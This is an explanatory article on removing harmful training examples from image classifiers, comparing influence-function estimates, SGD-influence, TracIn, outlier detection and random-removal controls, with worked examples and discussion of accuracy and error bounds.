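# Removing harmful training examples from image classifiers: influence scores, outlier detection and random removal compared

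## What makes a training example harmful, and how removal is tested

Data cleansing, in machine learning, means removing training examples so that a model retrained on the rest performs better. Since at least the 1970s, statisticians have looked for observations that distort a fitted line. Image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, present the same problem, but their training sets contain tens of thousands of images or more, too many for anyone to inspect them all. One family of methods chooses examples to remove by estimating how much each one affects the model (its influence). Another, outlier detection, looks for examples that differ from the others. Removing examples at random is the control for both.

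A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of examples $z = (x, y)$ in which $x$ is an input, such as the pixels of an image, and $y$ is the label that names its class. The model's behaviour depends on a list of numbers, its parameters $\theta$. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model with those parameters predicts the label of $z$, and training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. The gradient of the loss collects its slopes with respect to every parameter, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, takes many such steps, each computed on a small random batch $S_t$ of training examples:

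$$\theta^{[t+1]} = \theta^{[t]} - \frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i;\theta^{[t]})$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. An example affects the model only through its gradient in the steps whose batch contains it. Removing the example slightly changes the parameters from which every later step starts.

Low training loss is weak evidence about performance on new images, because a large network can memorise its examples. Researchers therefore hold out two separate sets of data. In data cleansing, they use the validation set to guide the choice of what to remove, and the test set only to measure the result. A search through thousands of possible deletions will find some that improve results on the validation images by chance, so a gain on those images proves little about new ones.

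### The cleansing problem

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) defines the problem as finding a subset of the training examples such that the model trained without it is more accurate. Trying every subset is infeasible, because a training set of 50,000 images contains roughly $3 \times 10^{40}$ different sets of ten. The usual shortcut is to score each example separately and treat the worst-scoring ones as the subset.

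To test removal, researchers train a model on the full training set, score each example, remove as many of the highest-scoring examples as the removal budget allows, retrain on the rest, and compare the two models on the test set. Hara and colleagues did this with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They set aside 10,000 training images from each for validation, which left 50,000 digits and 40,000 photographs for training, and used each collection's 10,000 test images for the final comparison. They had in mind a user who would look through the suggested examples and delete the ones that don't belong, but in the experiments the deletion was automatic.

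The problem is stated in terms of accuracy, but the scores estimate a change in validation loss. Loss is much easier to estimate because it changes smoothly with the parameters, whereas accuracy jumps when a prediction flips from wrong to right. Deleting an example can therefore lower the loss without changing any predictions. Under the working definition, a training example is harmful if removing it and retraining lowers the loss on held-out data.

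Averaging an example's effect over all held-out data can also hide that it helps the model with one class and hurts it with another. *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (2025) scores harm separately for each class. It illustrates the method with a linear model on a two-class problem. Each round removed only the points scored as harmful to both classes, then retrained the model and recomputed the scores. Accuracy rose with every round.

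### Mislabelled, corrupted, unusual, harmful

A mislabelled example has the wrong class, such as a photograph of a car labelled as a truck. A corrupted example has a damaged input, such as an image with noise, pixelation or stripes, though its label may be correct. An unusual example, or outlier, lies far from most of the others, measured in pixels, in the features a network has learned or in gradients. An example of any of these kinds is harmful only if removing it improves the model's performance on held-out data. That effect depends on the rest of the training set, the training procedure and the held-out data, as well as on the example itself.

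Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, use probability to distinguish the other kinds. Mislabelling changes the distribution of labels given the input but leaves the distribution of inputs alone. With damaged pictures or pictures from a foreign source, only the distribution of inputs changes, and the pictures fall outside the range of the original data. Atypical examples, such as valid pictures taken from an odd angle, are rare but lie inside that range. The researchers advise against automatically removing atypical examples and suggest that a practitioner may even want to collect more of them. Distance from the rest of the data is not enough on its own to distinguish a rare but valid picture from a damaged one.

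A training example can have one of these properties without the others. An ordinary picture of a cat can be labeled "dog", so a mislabeled example need not be unusual. If half the images in a collection come from a camera with a scratched lens, the scratch is a corruption but isn't unusual. An altered input with a correct label may also do no damage. Hara and colleagues shifted their training images by a few pixels and flipped the photographs left to right, because such variation is a standard way to improve training.

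How much wrong labels hurt a model depends on the task and on the pattern of the errors. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) compared models trained with and without wrong labels. It found that test accuracy fell faster with wrong labels on the easy task of telling cats from dogs than on a harder task with medical image patches. Its explanation is that the classes of a hard task already lie close together, so a few swapped labels hardly change the data. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) cites work in which robust models tolerate errors spread evenly over the classes but lose up to about 20% of test accuracy when 20% of the labels are wrong and the errors favour particular classes. Both results concern wrong labels in bulk, so they don't show how many of the individual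 errors did any harm.

Correctly labelled examples can also be harmful. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) took a test image that a model had misclassified and listed the ten training images with the most harmful estimated influence on it. On MNIST, the experimenters had flipped the labels of all ten. On a collection of scans, they had flipped only three, and some of the harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts. The paper treats three in ten as a meaningful excess because only 20% of the training labels were flipped, but a random draw of ten would contain three or more flipped labels about a third of the time. The scan list therefore did little to identify wrong labels. It may still have identified harmful examples, but comparing it with the flipped labels cannot show whether it did.

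Probably the most damaging mistake is to treat unusual examples as harmful. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) reports a search of CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes, for training images that strongly help the network with a particular test image. The search found 1,015 such pairs. In most pairs, the two images resemble each other and are atypical of their class. The researchers then trained the network 100 times with the training images from these pairs and 100 times without them. Removing these images, at most 2% of the training set, lowered average test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the drop came from the test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Some drop was expected, because the training images were selected for being helpful. The experiment shows that unusual images can be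 very useful, but not that a typical outlier is. Myrtakis and colleagues cite several studies, including Hara's, in which anomalous training examples made little difference to performance either way.

### Four points and a line

A small example shows that a training point with an unusual input is not necessarily the one with a wrong label. Suppose we fit the line $y = \theta x$ by least squares to the points (1,1), (2,2), (10,10) and (2,4), and use (3,3) as the only validation point, with half the squared error as the loss. Three of the training points lie on $y = x$, including (10,10), which has an unusual input but a correct label. The fourth, (2,4), has an ordinary input and a wrong label.

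The least-squares slope is $\theta = \sum xy / \sum x^2$, which gives $113/109 = 1.037$ for all four points. The model predicts 3.110 at $x = 3$, and the validation loss is 0.006. Deleting each point in turn and refitting gives these results:

| Point removed | Refitted $\theta$ | Validation loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.037 | 0.0061 | |
| (1,1) | 1.037 | 0.0062 | +0.0001 |
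| (2,2) | 1.038 | 0.0065 | +0.0005 |
| (10,10) | 1.444 | 0.8889 | +0.8828 |
| (2,4) | 1.000 | 0.0000 | −0.0061 |

The last column gives the true leave-one-out effect, which is negative when a point is harmful. Only (2,4) is harmful. An outlier detector based on inputs would delete (10,10), the one point that kept the line in place, and make the loss about 147 times larger. Removing one point at random gives an average loss of 0.225, but almost all of that comes from one of the four possible deletions. The other three each leave the loss below 0.007.

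Whether a training example is harmful depends on the validation point and on the other training examples. If the validation point were (3,6), so that $y = 2x$ was the pattern of interest, deleting (2,4) would raise the loss from 4.18 to 4.50, and deleting (10,10) would lower it to 1.39. That makes (2,4) helpful and (10,10) harmful, the reverse of their original roles. With the validation point back at (3,3), deleting both points makes the slope exactly 1 and the loss zero, although adding their separate effects would predict a rise of about 0.877. Deleting the outlier (10,10) raises the loss only if the wrongly labelled point (2,4) is still in the training data. Any method that scores examples one at a time and then deletes a group can make this error.

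The example was built to show the distinction and doesn't prove anything about images. It has no test set, so the same point would be used both to select (2,4) for deletion and to judge whether the deletion worked.

### Why the control is random removal

Deleting 1,000 selected images removes those particular images and also shrinks the training set. Deleting 1,000 random images instead shrinks the training set by the same amount, so the difference between the two retrained models reflects the choice of images.

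Feldman and Zhang's results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, show how much a comparison with random removal can matter. They counted a training image as memorised if leaving it out of the training set lowered the network's estimated probability of classifying it correctly by at least 0.3. About 32% of the images met that condition. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6. Most of the loss therefore came from having a third less data, and the remaining 0.8 points reflect the extra value of the memorised images.

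The same control applies when removing examples planted by an attacker. *TraceGuard* (2026) removed equal numbers of examples by its own rule, by a rule based on similarity and density, and at random, and averaged the results over three training runs. Neither alternative suppressed the attack nearly as much as its own rule, so the smaller training set does not explain the effect.

A single random deletion run makes a poor control. *Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) gave wrong labels to 10% of CIFAR-10 and then removed growing shares of the data. Accuracy rose as examples with harmful scores were removed. With random deletion, accuracy fell at first, at around 5% removed, and then climbed. Random deletion shrinks the training set and leaves the share of wrong labels at about 10% on average, so there is no obvious reason for accuracy to climb. The most likely cause is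 chance, either in which examples were deleted or in the training run. Repeating the random deletion several times, and retraining the model each time, would show how large such swings are.

The random-removal control should sometimes match more than the number of examples removed. If a score selects mostly cats, removing them also changes the balance of the classes, unlike removing examples uniformly at random. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured how many training examples they had to remove before a model misclassified a given test image. For their random control, they removed examples from that image's own class.

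### Leave-one-out retraining

The table above came from leave-one-out retraining, which carries out the definition of harm literally: delete one example, train again, and see what happened to the held-out loss. For example $j$ the effect is

$$\Delta_j = L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{-j}) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta_{-j}$ are the parameters after training without it and $L_{\text{val}}$ is the average validation loss. This is why it serves as the reference for cheaper scores. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes it as the effect that influence functions, the best-known family of estimates, are meant to approximate. *dattri* (2024), a software library for such methods, includes the correlation with leave-one-out results among its benchmarks.

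Leave-one-out retraining takes one training run for every example, plus one for the full set. For 50,000 images, that is 50,001 runs, which would take a single machine 347 days at ten minutes a run. Hara and colleagues call the exact computation demanding even for about 100 examples, and they checked their estimates against it on training sets of 200. The *dattri* paper used 5,000 leave-one-out models on MNIST for each of two simple model types, which is feasible because such models train quickly.

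Even unlimited time would not quite solve the problem, because the same data can produce different models. SGD starts from random parameters and draws its batches in random order, and with a neural network both affect the result. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) describe each training run as a sample from a distribution of possible models. Deleting an example shifts that distribution, but the difference between two runs also includes random variation. They also identify MNIST images whose removal changes the spread of the results considerably but barely moves the average, an effect that a single number like $\Delta_j$ does not capture.

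Random variation between training runs often changes a model more than removing a single image does. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured leave-one-out effects for a small network on 150 MNIST images from three classes and on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with ten training runs for each condition, and tested whether each effect differed from zero. When the starting parameters varied between runs, the average p-value (the probability of a result at least as large if the true effect were zero) was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. When only the order of the batches varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.487. Each image made up 1/150 or 1/500 of the training set. In a set of 50,000 images, its share would be at least a hundred times smaller, and its effect presumably even harder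 to detect.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the same kind of noise for whole subsets. They trained a network repeatedly on each of many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and separated the variance in its outputs due to the subset from the variance due to the run. For the median test image, the run variance was 3.43 times the subset variance. Averaging over $R$ runs divides the run variance by $R$, so for subsets like these, which differ in many images, it takes 35 runs per subset to reduce the run variance to a tenth of the subset variance.

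The obvious remedy is again to average over many runs. Bae and colleagues define the expected leave-one-out effect as the mean result over many runs without the example minus the mean over many runs with it. Feldman and Zhang measure the effect as a change in the probability of a correct prediction, and estimate that $n$ examples require about $n/\sigma^2$ runs, where $\sigma$ is the acceptable standard deviation of each estimate. For 50,000 examples and a rather crude $\sigma$ of 0.1, this means five million runs, or 95 years at ten minutes each.

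Pairing the runs takes less compute. Hara and colleagues define a counterfactual run of SGD with the same starting parameters and the same batches as the original, but with one example left out wherever it would have appeared. They call the resulting difference in parameters SGD-influence, and it is due only to the missing example. *LoRIF* (2026) combined pairing with averaging to measure the effects of 50 examples on a small language model. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full data and 50 models with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. A paired comparison measures the effect within one particular run. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence scores from several standard methods change noticeably when the training data arrive in a different order, so an example that looks harmful in one run may look harmless in another.

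Cleansing needs a ranking good enough that removing the top group of images improves the model, but it does not need the exact effect of every image. Testing a ranking involves deleting that group, retraining, and repeating the process often enough to average out chance, which takes much less computation than measuring each image's effect. Hara and colleagues repeated their whole experiment 30 times on each dataset, with a new split between training and validation images each time. The ranking has to be computed without retraining, usually from quantities that one training run already provides.

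## Scoring examples by their influence on validation loss

Influence estimates use derivatives of the loss to predict what deleting an example would do, so they don't need a new training run for each one. An estimate of how the deletion would move the parameters comes first. The gradient of the validation loss then converts that movement into a change in loss. If $v$ is the average gradient over the validation set at the trained parameters $\theta$, then for a small movement

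$$\Delta_j \approx \langle v,\ \theta_{-j}-\theta\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. This number is the validation influence of example $j$, and cleansing deletes the examples with the most negative values first. Most of the difficulty lies in estimating the movement $\theta_{-j}-\theta$.

### The Koh and Liang estimate

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from robust statistics to machine learning. Their idea is to reduce an example's weight gradually instead of deleting it outright. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $N$ training examples, let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise it, and let $\theta(\epsilon)$ minimise $R(\theta)-\epsilon\,\ell(z_j;\theta)$. At $\epsilon=0$ this is the ordinary model, and at $\epsilon=1/N$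 example $j$ has dropped out of the average. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla R(\theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z_j;\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Now write $\delta=\theta(\epsilon)-\hat\theta$ for the movement and replace both gradients with their straight-line approximations around $\hat\theta$:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) - \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z_j;\hat\theta) + \left[H - \epsilon\,\nabla^2 \ell(z_j;\hat\theta)\right]\delta \approx 0$$

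Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The first term is zero because training has reached the minimum. The term $\epsilon\,\nabla^2\ell\,\delta$ multiplies two small quantities, so the derivation drops it. Solving for $\delta$ and setting $\epsilon=1/N$ gives

$$\theta_{-j}-\hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta), \qquad \Delta_j \approx \frac{1}{N}\,v^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta)$$

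Koh and Liang define their score for an increase in weight, so its sign is the reverse of this one.

The formula can be read as a balance of forces. Each example pulls on the parameters with a force equal to its gradient, and at the minimum the $N$ forces cancel. Deleting an example upsets this balance, and the parameters move until the remaining forces cancel. The Hessian measures how strongly the remaining data resists movement in each direction. Koh and Liang showed why the Hessian matters with a linear classifier that separates ones from sevens in MNIST. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image from the test image's class appeared helpful and every image from the other class appeared harmful. Including it made many images from the test image's own class appear harmful.

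We can test the approximation on the four points from the previous section. With half the squared error as the loss, example $j$ has gradient $x_j(\theta x_j-y_j)$ and $H=\sum x^2/N = 109/4$, so removing example $j$ changes the slope by an estimated $x_j(\hat\theta x_j-y_j)/109$. The validation gradient at (3,3) is $9(\hat\theta-1)=0.330$.

| Point removed | Change in $\theta$, estimated | Change in $\theta$, true | Change in loss, estimated | Change in loss, true |
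|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | +0.0003 | +0.0003 | +0.0001 | +0.0001 |
| (2,2) | +0.0013 | +0.0014 | +0.0004 | +0.0005 |
| (10,10) | +0.034 | +0.408 | +0.0111 | +0.8828 |
| (2,4) | −0.035 | −0.037 | −0.0117 | −0.0061 |

The estimates have the right signs and put the four points in the right order by their effect on the loss. A cleansing method that used this ranking would delete (2,4) and keep the rest. The estimated sizes are much less reliable, especially for a point that dominates the fit. For (10,10), the estimated change in slope is about a twelfth of the true change because the estimate drops the term for the example's own share of the curvature. For this model, the true change equals the estimate divided by $1-x_j^2/109$. That divisor is 0.96 for (2,4) but only 0.08 for (10,10), which supplies 100 of the 109 units of curvature.

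The conversion to loss adds its own error. The estimated drop in validation loss from deleting (2,4) is 0.0117, but the loss is only 0.0061 to begin with and cannot go below zero. The estimate is too large because it extends the current slope in a straight line past the bottom of the loss curve.

### Convexity, convergence and damping

Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum), and that training has reached that minimum. Logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, meets these conditions if its loss penalises large parameters and training runs long enough. Using MNIST, with 55,000 training images, they selected the 500 with the largest estimated effects on the loss for one misclassified test image, and retrained the model without each in turn.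 The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

Influence estimates can be inaccurate when the loss has a sharp corner, as it does in many neural networks. For a linear classifier with such a loss, the formula greatly overestimated the effects, because the second derivative is zero on either side of the corner and doesn't indicate how near the corner is. Computing the influence on a slightly rounded version of the loss raised the correlation with retraining to 0.95.

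Neural networks violate the other assumptions too. Many different parameter settings fit the training data about equally well, so there is no single minimum to shift. Training also usually stops before the gradient reaches zero. The Hessian can then have zero or negative eigenvalues, which are the loss's curvatures along particular directions. If any eigenvalue is zero, the Hessian has no inverse. If one is negative, the formula moves the parameters the wrong way along that direction.

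The standard remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number large enough to make every eigenvalue positive. This penalises movement away from the current parameters, but it also changes the scores. Without damping, the inverse multiplies a direction with curvature 0.001 by 1,000. With $\lambda=0.01$ the factor is 91, and with $\lambda=1$ it is about 1. For a direction with curvature 10, the factor stays close to 0.1 in all three cases. Heavy damping therefore removes most of the information in the Hessian, and as $\lambda$ grows, the scores become proportional to the dot product of each example's gradient with the validation gradient.

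Koh and Liang tried damping with $\lambda=0.01$ on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps. To measure the actual changes in loss, they deleted one image at a time and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

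An alternative is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is derived by approximating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, recommend using it with damping, since it can still have zero eigenvalues.

### Avoiding the matrix

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries, which would take four terabytes at four bytes each, so influence calculations never build it. Because the Hessian is symmetric, the formula needs only the single vector $s=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}v$, and each example's score is then $\langle s,\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta)\rangle/N$. Scoring the whole training set therefore takes one solve, plus one gradient and one inner product per example.

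Conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method, finds $s$ by minimising $\tfrac12 t^\top(H+\lambda I)t-v^\top t$ over $t$. Each iteration uses a product of the form $Hu$, which is the gradient of $\langle \nabla R(\theta),u\rangle$ with $u$ held fixed. Automatic differentiation can compute this product in about the time it takes to compute an ordinary gradient. However, each iteration passes through all the training data, so the method becomes slow for large training sets.

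LiSSA, the usual stochastic method, starts from $r_0=v$ and repeats

$$r_i = v + (I-H_i)\,r_{i-1}$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian for one randomly chosen example or a small batch. It is a matrix version of the series $1/a = 1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\cdots$, and it works if the loss has been scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1. On MNIST, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 iterations and got accurate results without looking at every training image. Flat directions are the problem. If the curvature is 0.001, the series needs about 4,600 terms to come within 1% of its limit. Stopping early leaves those directions too small, much as damping does.

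Zhu and Cangelosi note that LiSSA often takes thousands of iterations, and they describe EK-FAC as the alternative for large networks. EK-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer as a product of two much smaller matrices, which are easy to invert. Zhu and Cangelosi's error analysis favours EK-FAC, but it assumes that the approximation has the same eigenvectors as the true curvature matrix, so it leaves out the error introduced by splitting that matrix into layers and factors.

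### SGD-influence: following the training run

Hara and colleagues avoid the question of where the minimum would move. Their SGD-influence is the gap $d_t=\theta_{-j}^{[t]}-\theta^{[t]}$ between the actual run and its paired counterfactual run without example $j$. Until the example first appears, the runs are identical and $d_t=0$. At the step $\pi$ whose batch contains it, the counterfactual run omits one gradient, which opens a gap of

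$$d_{\pi+1}=\frac{\eta_\pi}{|S_\pi|}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta^{[\pi]})$$

After that, both runs process the same batches from slightly different parameters. Their batch gradients differ by about $H^{[t]}d_t$, where $H^{[t]}$ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch, so

$$d_{t+1}\approx (I-\eta_t H^{[t]})\,d_t$$

Each later step shrinks the gap in directions where the loss curves upwards, leaves it unchanged in flat directions and enlarges it where the loss curves downwards. Multiplying the gap by the factor from each step gives the gap at the end of training. If the example appears once per epoch (one pass through the data), the method repeats this calculation for each appearance and adds the results.

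A single pass over the same four points in the order (1,1), (2,2), (10,10), (2,4), starting from $\theta=0$ with a learning rate of 0.005, gives a slope of 0.542. Skipping (10,10) leaves the slope at 0.064, a change of −0.478. The recursion gives the same figure because the curvature of a squared error doesn't depend on the slope. Skipping (2,4) changes the slope by −0.030 and raises the validation loss by 0.127. The mislabelled point is helpful in this run because the slope is still well below 1, so any point that pulls it upwards is useful. SGD-influence therefore measures an example's effect on the model that training produced, which can have the opposite sign from its effect at the minimum.

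The recursion is no longer exact once the example appears repeatedly, because the factors for later epochs include the deleted example's curvature even though the counterfactual run does not use that example. If full-batch gradient descent runs on all four points until it converges, the estimate for (10,10) approaches +0.034, the same value as the Koh and Liang estimate and wrong for the same reason. More generally, when full-batch training converges, the sum of these products tends to $H^{-1}$ divided by the learning rate, and the two estimates coincide. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a related result for stochastic training. Under certain assumptions, which do not include convexity, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long enough run.

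### Retracing the steps backwards

Hara and colleagues compute the gap backwards, which scores all the training examples at once, because computing it forwards would require storing a separate vector for each example.

1. During training, save the batch $S_t$, the learning rate $\eta_t$ and the parameters $\theta^{[t]}$ at every step.
2. After training, set $u$ to the average validation gradient at the final parameters, and set every example's score to zero.
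3. Go through the saved steps from last to first. At step $t$, add $\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\langle u,\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta^{[t]})\rangle$ to the score of each example $j$ in the batch.
4. Before moving to the previous step, replace $u$ with $u-\eta_t H^{[t]}u$.

The vector $u$ measures how a small change in the parameters at a given step would affect the final validation loss. As the algorithm moves back through the training steps, it multiplies $u$ by $(I-\eta_tH^{[t]})$ at each one, which is the only update to $u$ required for scoring examples in earlier batches. It again computes the product $H^{[t]}u$ without forming the matrix $H^{[t]}$.

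The retracing time is proportional to the number of steps times the batch size times the time to compute one gradient, so it is a fixed multiple of the training time. Storage is the bigger problem. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 40,000 photographs, batches of 64 and 20 epochs, which gives 12,500 steps per run. For a network with a million parameters, the saved copies would take up 50 gigabytes. Hara and colleagues therefore also tried retracing only the last epoch, which cuts the number of copies to 625, or 2.5 gigabytes. Every image still receives a score, because each appears once in that epoch. This shortcut ignores any remaining effect of an image from the first 19 epochs, but it performed about as well as the full version in their cleansing experiments.

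### What the two error theorems guarantee

Hara and colleagues prove one bound for convex losses and another for non-convex ones. Both bounds apply to a single pass through the data, but their experiments used 5 to 20 passes.

The convex theorem assumes that all curvatures lie between two positive numbers $\lambda$ and $\Lambda$ (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to damping) and that the learning rate never exceeds $1/\Lambda$. The error in the estimated parameter change is then at most

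$$\sqrt{2\left(h_j(\lambda)^2+h_j(\Lambda)^2\right)}, \qquad h_j(a)=\frac{\eta_\pi}{|S_\pi|}\prod_{s=\pi+1}^{T-1}(1-\eta_s a)\,\|\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta^{[\pi]})\|$$

where $T$ is the index of the final parameters. The bound shrinks as more steps follow the example's appearance. But a lemma in the same paper shows that the true SGD-influence is itself no larger than $h_j(\lambda)$. An estimator that returned zero for every example would thus satisfy the theorem as well. The theorem keeps the error from growing out of control, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores have the right sign or the right order.

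For non-convex losses, the theorem assumes that gradients are no longer than $G$, that curvatures are at most $\Lambda$, and that the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the parameters move. With a learning rate proportional to $\gamma/\sqrt{T}$, the error is at most

$$\frac{e^{O(\gamma\Lambda\sqrt{T})}\,\gamma^2\,T\,G^2L}{\Lambda}$$

If $L=0$, the curvature never changes and the estimate is exact, as in the one-pass example above. Otherwise the bound grows exponentially in the square root of the number of steps, so a run four times as long has twice the exponent. The experiments on neural networks used a fixed learning rate, for which the same argument gives growth that is exponential in the number of steps. Over thousands of steps, such a bound becomes too large to be of much use in estimating the actual error.

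One conference reviewer of the paper by Hara and colleagues wrote that its non-convex bound becomes loose as the number of steps increases. Another considered the convex theorem unimportant, because the convex case was already understood, and the non-convex theorem not useful. The evidence for SGD-influence therefore has to come from experiments.

### TracIn and self-influence

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, leaves the Hessian out altogether. In its ideal form, training uses one example per step, and each example gets credit for the fall in a held-out example's loss during the steps that use it. The credits of all the training examples then add up to the total fall in that loss over the run. A step moves the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(z;\theta^{[t]})$, so the fall is about $\eta_t\langle\nabla\ell(z;\theta^{[t]}),\nabla\ell(z';\theta^{[t]})\rangle$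 for a training example $z$ and a held-out example $z'$. The practical version adds this up over $k$ saved copies of the model, or checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\langle\nabla\ell(z;\theta^{[t_i]}),\nabla\ell(z';\theta^{[t_i]})\rangle$$

A positive score means the example lowered the loss, so a negative score marks it as harmful, as with validation influence. Averaging the second gradient over the validation set gives a score for choosing which examples to remove.

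The first approximation was accurate on an MNIST network, where the predicted fall in a test image's loss at each step correlated at 0.978 with the actual fall. The choice of checkpoints matters more. Gradients are small late in training, and a single checkpoint from the middle of the run matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one did. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, also says that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

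SGD-influence follows an example's effect through every later training step to the final model. TracIn scores the example by how much the loss falls when the model trains on it, even if later steps would have undone that fall or achieved it anyway. If the training set contains two copies of the same image, deleting one changes little because the other remains. Leave-one-out retraining therefore measures a small effect for each copy, while TracIn gives both full credit. Garima and colleagues count this in TracIn's favour, because the two copies together are influential. For cleansing, TracIn is the better guide if both copies are deleted, but not if only one is.

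Self-influence uses the same formulas with the training example in place of the held-out one. It estimates how much an example's own loss would rise if it were absent from training. The Koh and Liang version is

$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta)$$

and TracIn's is a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths. Neither needs a validation set. A wrongly labelled image tends to score high because the other images give the model no reason to predict its label, so the model has to learn it from that image alone. A rare image with a correct label can score high for the same reason.

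Self-influence also cannot distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones, since it is never negative when the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues. Its estimated values are 0.136 for the mislabelled point (2,4), 0.124 for (10,10), and below 0.001 for the other two points. Refitting the line gives true values of 0.144 for (2,4) and 9.81 for (10,10). The point with by far the highest true self-influence is therefore the most important one to keep when cleansing the data. The estimate ranks the mislabelled point first only because it understates the effect of (10,10).

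### How accurate the estimates were on 200 examples

Hara and colleagues compared SGD-influence with the Koh and Liang estimate on training sets small enough to compute each example's influence exactly. They drew 200 examples from each of three datasets: census records from Adult, messages about two kinds of computer hardware from 20Newsgroups, and ones and sevens from MNIST. They trained a logistic regression and a small network with two layers of eight units on each set. They then ran the counterfactual training for all 200 examples and repeated the procedure with 100 different random draws.

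Their main measure was Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if every pair is in the same order, 0 if half the pairs are, and −1 if none is. The averages were:

| Data | Logistic regression, SGD-influence | Logistic regression, Koh and Liang | Small network, SGD-influence | Small network, Koh and Liang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20Newsgroups | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
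| MNIST | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

On MNIST with logistic regression, SGD-influence put about 97% of the pairs in the right order and the Koh and Liang estimate 85%. With the small network, which had 16 hidden units, the shares fell to about 72% and 63%, where guessing would get 50%. Cleansing depends mostly on the examples with the most extreme scores, so the researchers also compared the ten most positive and ten most negative examples in each ranking. For the MNIST network, SGD-influence found roughly 11 of the 20 and the Koh and Liang estimate between eight and nine.

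The test also favours SGD-influence by design. The reference was the result of the counterfactual run, which is what SGD-influence estimates, while Koh and Liang's formula estimates the shift in a minimum. The logistic regression on MNIST ran for only five epochs with a falling learning rate, so it may not have come close to its minimum. The reference also used the same linear conversion from parameters to loss, so the comparison leaves out the error that made the estimate for (2,4) twice as large as it should have been.

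Hara and colleagues also damped the Hessian for the networks by adding a constant to its diagonal. A reviewer of their paper asked whether a badly chosen constant had handicapped the baseline, especially on MNIST, where the gap looked largest. Koh and Liang proposed damping for Hessians with negative eigenvalues, so the reviewer was wrong to suspect that they meant it only as a cure for numerical instability. But the concern about the constant's size is fair, because the published paper gives it as 1.0 (the review says 0.1), which is 100 times the value Koh and Liang used for their own network. A constant that large would flatten most of the differences between weakly curved directions. Results for several values would have shown whether the choice handicapped the baseline.

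Too much damping can't explain the gap for logistic regression, because the researchers describe adding the constant only for the networks. For logistic regression, they report that very small eigenvalues sometimes made the Koh and Liang estimate unstable, which is the opposite problem. The experiment supports SGD-influence as the better predictor of what happens in a short SGD run, but it is weaker evidence about how the two methods would compare with well-chosen damping.

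### The dispute over deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the Koh and Liang estimate on progressively larger networks. They began with a network small enough for the Hessian to be computed exactly, trained on iris flower measurements. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Because the Hessian was exact, these errors came from the approximation, not the solver.

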